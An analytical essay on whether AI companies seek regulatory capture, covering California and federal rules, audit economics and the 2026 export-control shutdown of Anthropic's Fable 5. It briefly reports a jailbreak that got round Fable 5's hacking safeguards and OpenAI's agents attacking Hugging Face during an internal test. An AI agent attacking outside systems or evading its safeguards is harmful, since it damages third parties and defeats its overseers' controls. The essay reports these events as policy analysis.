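In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. He repeated the accusation in September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the leading developers to slow down together. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the companies wanted to "form a cartel". Sacks invests in technology start-ups, which gives him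 an interest in the dispute.

Members of a cartel agree to compete less with one another, while an entry barrier keeps other companies out. Amodei's proposal raises the problem of a cartel, because competitors who discuss how fast each will release products may break antitrust law. He acknowledged this and wanted the government to mediate the discussions or at least make them possible.

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, also warned of an "oligopoly that controls all of our policy", according to Asianet Newsable's *AI regulation push a 'dangerous' bid for oligopoly*. Lonsdale has invested in Anthropic and would presumably profit if it became part of an oligopoly, so his warning deserves more weight than a competitor's, although his venture firm also backs other technology companies.

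Critics also say that safety campaigners are too close to the companies that would profit from regulation. Townhall points out that Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, directs money to groups that campaign on AI safety. The financial tie is real, but some of these groups want much stricter regulation than Anthropic does. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped to found, organised a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence. Such a ban would severely damage Anthropic, so a wish to protect his investment is a poor explanation for Tallinn's support of the institute.

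### How the companies reply

At the 2023 hearing, Altman said that new rules should not hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source models. His proposed licence would have applied only above a threshold. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". If OpenAI had a settled plan to use licences as protection from competitors, it probably would not have argued against them once it was larger and had more to protect.

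Amodei answered Sacks in October 2025 with two arguments. He pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with revenue under $500 million from its main requirements. He also said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm them. The first argument is good, and anyone can check it against the law. The second is weaker because most of the start-ups that buy Anthropic's models are not the ones that might build models to replace them.

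Lehane (2026) announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* on 9 September that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory federal requirements and would support state bills until Congress acted. The company's stated reason is that AI is starting to speed up its own development, a prospect that Lehane said "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The announcement came less than two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The company may have hoped to influence rules that now looked likely anyway, which is a selfish motive but different from keeping out rivals.

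### What the rules would cost their supporters

A company's support for a rule is little evidence of sincerity if the rule would cost it nothing. The table compares the two companies' positions with the costs each company would face.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Cost to the two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Opposed | Cautious support after amendments | Audits, shutdown capability, large fines |
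| SB 53, California (2025) | Asked for other ways to comply | Supported | Published safety plans, incident reports |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Supported | Supported | A yearly independent audit |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California (2026) | Supported | Supported | Nothing, unless they choose to have an audit |
| National rules (2026) | Supported | Supported | Compulsory tests, possibly a blocked release |

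OpenAI changed its position the most. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to let developers meet the state's requirements through the European Union's code of practice or an agreement with CAISI. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. A year later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked California to add rules to SB 53.

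Bordelon (2026), in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, gives a less flattering account of the change. Because the industry could not get the federal law it wanted, OpenAI was lobbying large states to pass safety laws "that the industry can live with", hoping that enough similar state laws would amount to a national policy. This is a plan for mild and uniform regulation, and its success does not depend on start-ups closing.

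Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, the day OpenAI announced its support. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* treats the companies' approval as a reason for suspicion. But SB 813 requires nothing from any developer. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) tells a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. It then states that no company has to hire one in order to develop or operate AI. (Gizmodo also describes a new state safety commission, which legislators had removed before the final vote.)

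AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 before they can sell audits of whether an AI company's internal controls meet state law. They must also avoid financial interests that could impair their judgement (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

Neither law can directly bankrupt a small AI developer, but they could put one at a disadvantage if large customers began to insist on audits or if courts gave audits much weight. SB 813 makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, in lawsuits over harm from an AI system. The state must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, whose advice could shape later mandatory standards.

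If the two laws create a barrier, it will probably be for auditors. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimates that the registry, under an earlier draft, would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the law's other requirements, so large accounting firms may more plausibly be the ones that back regulation because they profit from it.

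National rules would burden the companies much more. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* says OpenAI wants common tests, independent assessment, incident reports and evaluations that a model must pass before release. Amodei went further in June 2026, when he compared frontier models with aircraft and said the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails high safety standards. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the five principles for legislation he published in November would also let the government stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

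Blocked or delayed releases hurt large companies most. Suppose a new model would raise any company's revenue by a tenth. A four-week delay would then cost the $10 billion company about $77 million, nearly four times its audit bill, and the $50 million company about $400,000. (A start-up that was running out of money could still suffer more from the wait.)

Delays can also help rivals catch up. Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Townhall claims that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, and the postponement delays the model's release equally, Anthropic has given up about a third of its lead over open models. A compulsory slowdown for all developers would remove this disadvantage, so a company would have good reason to want one whether it is sincerely concerned about safety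 or trying to protect its lead.

### Which designs favour large companies

Types of regulation vary greatly in how much they burden small developers. They also vary in how they affect developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download.

| Type of rule | Effect on a small developer | Effect on an open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Heavy: it needs permission before it can earn anything | Heavy: nobody can recall the model, so officials may demand more proof |
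| Compute threshold | None at first, but more over time | Depends on the size of the model |
| Revenue threshold | None until it grows | Exempts universities and most non-profits, but not Meta |
| Compulsory audit | Heavy if it pays a fixed fee | Manageable, unless the audit covers what users do with the model |
| Disclosure | Light: it can copy the plans of larger companies | Light |

Licensing is the most dangerous design because a company cannot compete until an official approves it. Established companies can argue that each applicant needs more study, and a cautious official has little to gain by disagreeing. Licensing protected established US airlines in this way for decades. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal is therefore better evidence for the charge than the laws OpenAI supported later.

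Compute thresholds exempt small developers at first, but can come to cover them as computation gets cheaper. Suppose a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and the price of computation halves every two years. In four years the same run would cost $25 million. The $20 million compliance cost would rise from 20% of the cost of training to 80%, and the rule would cover companies that legislators never had in mind. Ball makes a similar point about smaller firms. Legislators can avoid this by raising the threshold regularly or adding a revenue test.

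Under SB 53's revenue threshold, a company with $490 million in revenue would avoid the law's main duties, while one with $510 million would have to meet them. If the duties cost $20 million, they would equal 3.9% of the second company's revenue, about 20 times the share that a $10 billion company would pay. The companies just above the threshold may be the most serious challengers to the leading companies.

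Revenue is also a poor measure of what an AI start-up can afford, because investors may give it billions of dollars before it sells anything. The FRONTIER Act would require audits only from companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. An audit costing $20 million a year would come to $60 million over that period, or at most 6% of such a company's development spending. The price of computing power keeps out far more rivals than such an audit would.

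Townhall contrasts audits with liability, which it says grows with what a product does and so would cost Anthropic more. It complains that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability. But Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047 asked for more reliance on liability, nearly the opposite of what one would expect if the charge were true. The government could also remove the fixed cost of audits by testing models at its own expense.

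### Open-weight models

An open-weight developer may be unable to meet some requirements however much money it has. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the useful safeguards for frontier models, but a developer usually can't monitor copies running on other people's computers. People who download a model can also remove its safeguards, often with little computing power. A law that required all developers to monitor use and keep their safeguards in place would in effect ban powerful open-weight models.

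This would help Anthropic and OpenAI, which mainly sell access to models they run themselves. According to Townhall, Meta is the rival most at risk. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so it could easily afford an audit, but a duty it could not meet would still be a problem.

Safety is also a serious reason to treat open-weight models differently, because a developer can't withdraw one after discovering that it is dangerous. A rule against releasing the weights of a model that gives real help with biological weapons would therefore have a good public-interest justification. If the rule also covered models with no such ability, it would look more like protection for the largest companies. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of frontier open-weight models probably outweighed their added risks, but he warned that this could change.

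None of the state frontier laws now in force has this effect. SB 53 requires the developer of an open-weight model to publish its plans and reports, but not to control every copy. Meta called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

### Private certifiers in place of a central regulator

Ball wants the private certifiers he proposes to compete, partly to reduce the risk of capture. He thinks a single AI regulator would attract pressure from many groups besides AI companies. Lawyers, doctors and teachers might want it to restrict products that threaten their jobs. Lawyers, for example, could ask for a rule requiring a licensed lawyer to check any legal advice from an AI system. If one agency made all the rules, each group would need to persuade only that agency.

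He also doubts that Congress would fund a central regulator properly, since BIS lacks money despite bipartisan support. Philanthropists would readily pay for private bodies, and companies might share sensitive information more freely with a neutral private body than with an agency that could use it against them.

Ball adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. This is broadly fair, but one exception came in 2021, when Mark Zuckerberg suggested to Congress that large online platforms should lose some legal protection unless they had systems for finding unlawful content. Facebook already had such systems.

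SB 813 grew out of similar ideas. Its sponsor was Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. An earlier draft would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Legislators removed that protection, which was the main reason for a company to seek certification.

The certifiers may try to please the companies that pay them. An auditor with five clients that each pay $4 million would lose 20% of its income if a harsh report drove one away. SB 813 lets an assessed company pay its auditor and forbids payment that depends on the result, but the company can still hire someone else the next year. A draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

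Critics already question the independence of AI evaluators. Sacks said that METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years as an evaluator. If so, Accenture would be reluctant to lose that income, which would average $200 million a year.

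An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, examines pollution audits at nearly 500 factories. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less.

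In June 2026, Anthropic similarly proposed paying evaluators with government money or from a shared fund, so that they would not depend on any one developer. This would make private certification much more credible, though less so if the companies chose who ran the fund. There are also only a few frontier developers, so an auditor who offended several might find little other work in the field.

### Whether both charges can be true

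The charges that companies block rules and that they want rules can both be true, partly because companies differ. Andreessen and Horowitz, who invest in many start-ups, pay for campaigns against strict state laws, while Anthropic wants binding rules. OpenAI is harder to classify because its president helped pay for the same campaigns, while the company came to support state safety laws.

A company can also support some rules and oppose others. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have placed heavy burdens on it, and supported SB 813, which imposes none. This is more consistent with trying to limit its own burdens than with trying to exclude start-ups.

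The evidence that companies weakened regulation is better than the evidence that regulation would keep out smaller competitors. Letters and amendments connect companies to the weakening of California's laws. A plausible motive and some suggestive proposals support the entry-barrier charge, but by December 2026 no American AI law had imposed a large fixed cost on small developers. For now the charge is mostly a prediction, which Carpenter and Moss would not accept as proof.

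The prediction could still come true, and a single law could justify both charges. Suppose Congress requires a thorough audit that costs $20 million, and companies then persuade the agency to drop the difficult tests but keep the paperwork, so that the audit still costs $15 million. The public would lose most of the safety benefit, and the company with $50 million in revenue would still pay 30% of it for the audit.

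## Control by executive order and private agreement

No American statute requires a company to get permission before it releases an AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed that requirement on Anthropic by letter, and the company withdrew its two newest models from users everywhere within five hours. The government could stop a frontier model without a law specifically on AI. Whether this is good oversight depends on how officials decide when to use the power and who can check them.

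### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few organisations access to Mythos, a model that could find unknown weaknesses in software and combine them into working attacks. Security officials wanted to examine such models before they spread. President Trump was due to sign an order about this on 21 May, and Lennett reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) that the White House had already invited AI executives. Trump shelved the order because he thought it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 2 June he signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

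The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). Agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to deal with the government before releasing a model (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The order expressly disclaimed any power to create a licence or permit requirement (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

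The order also shows some industry influence. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says that some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. Those officials therefore got 60 of the 76 days they wanted cut. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, says that Trump dropped the 90-day period after industry leaders argued that it would slow American AI relative to China.

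The companies asked for a shorter review and got one, and the president's stated reason matched their argument. The public may not have lost anything, because the review is voluntary and a good cyber test may not take longer than a month. The secrecy of the finished framework, which was still unpublished in September, is a more serious problem.

### How the government stopped Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against use in hacking. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times beforehand and that officials had not objected. Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards.

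Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject, and that they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the cyber abilities of other companies' frontier models worried him too. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

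The rest happened quickly:

- **12 June, about 1 p.m.:** Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by the account of a source at the company. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor.
- **5:21 p.m.:** Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model.
- **About 10 p.m.:** Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, because it could not reliably check its users' nationality.
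- **26 June:** Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, together with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own.
- **30 June:** Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The licence requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic employees, unless they were permanent residents. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline worldwide, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

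*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed, in exchange for the lifting of export controls on its models, to look for and address security weaknesses, work on standards for later models, and tell officials about malicious use. A regulator might well want these duties to apply to every developer, but the government negotiated them with only one. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear which technical or policy changes had satisfied the Commerce Department.

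### The legal basis for the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell an individual company that it needs a licence for certain exports. BIS does not have to invite comments first or publish the letter. It had already sent Nvidia such letters about products for China (HSF Kramer, *License to Model*, 2026).

Lutnick cited two powers in the letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis in Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The first is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second is a BIS regulation that allows the agency to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

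The main doubt is whether using a model is an export. Someone in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's computers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software, without a transfer of the underlying technology or source code, was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

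Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the country already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If laborious copying does not make object code an export, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

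The second power is also a poor match for the letter. The regulation concerns military intelligence in listed countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person in the world. A British member of Parliament said hospitals in his country had been using Fable 5.

The government has one better argument in the definition of controlled "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). If the rules control a hacking tool, a model's instructions for building one might count as technology. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it justifies blocking every answer only if Anthropic's safeguards did not work, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the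 letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so a court may have nothing left to decide. A challenge would have been difficult anyway. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warns that courts give the government considerable leeway on national security. The U.S. Code also exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its sections on rulemaking and judicial review. A company can still argue that an official exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but it cannot make the usual claim that an agency acted arbitrarily. *Loper Bright* may not help either, because the Supreme Court based that decision on the same Act.

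The exemption is much older than the dispute over AI. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, called an earlier version unnecessary and recommended repealing it.

### What reasons officials gave, and who decided

The letter did not explain what danger the models posed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic claimed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and agreed that the government had overreacted, though it was Anthropic that had shown her the report.

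David Sacks, who was still advising the White House, gave the fullest public defence. He said that a trusted partner found the jailbreak, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (summarised in Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). An American official later said the government had run its own tests. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds another possible reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it.

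Officials already distrusted Anthropic. They had approved its list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos. The company later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered the letter without being the main reason for it.

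Lutnick acted at Trump's direction. Transformer attributes the decision to a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access. CAISI had little influence on the shutdown, but the government's technical experts had more say over how the ban ended. Axios reports that CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first fixes as inadequate.

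### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request rather than an order, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he did not like "the government picking the customers", according to CNA. The wider release was still on hold on 3 July, but the administration later approved it.

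A company may find such a request hard to refuse after watching a rival lose its best models overnight. Suppose a delay costs the company $10 million a day, and refusing carries a 20% chance of an export order that would cost it $1 billion. The expected cost of refusing is then $200 million, so the company would do better to accept any delay shorter than 20 days, even if it was sure that a court would eventually find the order illegal.

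In June, ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed a licensing system, an administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government first. If officials apply that requirement consistently, the United States has a licensing system in practice.

### The White House Accord, the Super Intelligence Force and the FTC

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court or agency can enforce it.

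The accord is weaker than California's SB 53, although it mentions auditors and SB 53 does not require any. California can fine a company that ignores the safety plan it published under SB 53, but if a company dismisses its auditor under the accord, the president can only object or punish it through means outside the accord.

Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head the new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. Trump could not give the Force new legal authority over companies just by announcing it, so it depends on the powers its members already have. A later president could disband it.

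Unlike CAISI, the FTC can compel a company to produce documents, and the company can contest its orders at a hearing and in court. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have been the original reason for it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so the White House may have some influence over the inquiry.

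### How these tools compare with a statute

The FRONTIER Act, as its sponsors introduced it in July, is a convenient comparison because it would also let the government stop a model.

| | Export letter to Anthropic | June order and GPT-5.6 request | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act (not passed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published standards | None | The test is classified, and the framework was still unpublished in September | General promises | A compute threshold in the law, with detailed rules from Commerce |
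| Reasons | None in the letter | Officials need not give any | No official decision to explain | The commerce secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Appeal | Very limited | None, since the company formally consents | None | The company can go to court |
| Equal treatment | One company | Depends on whom officials ask | Six companies signed | All developers above the thresholds |
| Permanence | "Until further notice"; lifted after 18 days | The next president can revoke the order | Depends on continued goodwill | The law lasts until Congress changes it; emergency orders expire after 45 or 90 days |

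A statute would not guarantee fair decisions. A commerce secretary could still single out a company the president disliked by declaring that only its models posed an "imminent" risk. But the secretary would have to make a formal finding, and a judge could review whether the evidence supported it.

Anthropic had asked for something similar. Shortly before the letter, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but he also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In June, the company therefore objected mainly to the lack of a fair procedure and the weakness of the evidence.

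### The case for discretion

Speed is the best argument for letting officials act without detailed rules. Jassy spoke to Bessent on a Thursday, and Fable 5 was offline by Friday night. An ordinary federal rule would typically have taken at least two months, which would have been much too long if the jailbreak really had let criminals attack banks or hospitals.

Secrecy can also be necessary. A public explanation of how Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards might have taught other people to do it. And the technology changes so quickly that a fixed legal threshold may fail to cover the next dangerous model.

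These are good reasons to give the government an emergency power, but not to leave that power without limits. Congress could let an official suspend a model the same day, as long as the official gave confidential reasons to the company and a judge, and the order soon expired. The government could have acted just as fast in June under such a law, and Anthropic would have known what it had to fix.

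### Retaliation, favouritism and private bargains

Anthropic was already fighting the administration when the export letter arrived. The Pentagon had wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. After the talks failed, the government told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American business. Anthropic challenged the label in court. When the letter became public, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

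The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that if the restrictions were legal and necessary, the administration should have imposed them on many other models. Officials answered that no other model had reached Mythos's level. Their answer has some support, because two weeks later they also held back GPT-5.6, a model from Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. They treated OpenAI much more gently, but OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and cooperated, so the comparison cannot settle whether officials singled out Anthropic.

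Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". An unexplained order can create this doubt even if the officials who issued it had good motives. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that Commerce could have ended the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and what Anthropic had to do about it.

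The list of trusted partners created another opportunity for favouritism. Mythos 5 helps its users find and repair weaknesses in their software. A company on the list could start using it on 26 June, while a competitor left off had to wait. The list had no published criteria for inclusion.

Private bargaining also lets officials get around legal limits. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed for a stock market listing, so a long shutdown could have been disastrous for it. A company in that position might agree to terms that the government could not lawfully impose. The public cannot comment on such a deal beforehand and may not learn its exact terms.

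Fear of the government may also make companies less candid. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the letter could discourage laboratories from being open with officials about their models. The government has few legal rights to information from AI companies, so it can't easily obtain what they stop volunteering.

### Whether this was strong oversight

The shutdown shows that the US government has power over AI companies. With one letter, it removed a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Foreign employees also lost access, which affected the company's internal work. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

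The government controlled who could use a finished model but had no comparable control over how companies trained and tested models. In early July, officials were holding daily technical discussions with OpenAI about the release of GPT-5.6. Days later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The attack mainly involved an unreleased research model, so even a strict review of GPT-5.6 would probably not have revealed the danger.

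The executive branch clearly had more power than Anthropic in June. The letter is poor evidence of regulatory capture, because it hurt one of the largest developers and Amazon's investment in it. A rival might have wanted that result, but there is no public evidence that any of the five unnamed companies asked for a ban. Industry did better when the administration made general policy. It obtained a shorter review in the June order, and the September accord left companies largely to police themselves.

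Governing by executive order and private agreement may increase industry influence in the long run. A company can protect itself by complying with published rules, but if a few officials can quickly decide its future, it has more reason to build relationships with them, as Jensen Huang did before Nvidia won permission to sell its chips to China. An American official told Axios that Anthropic eventually understood it had to be on the same side as the government.
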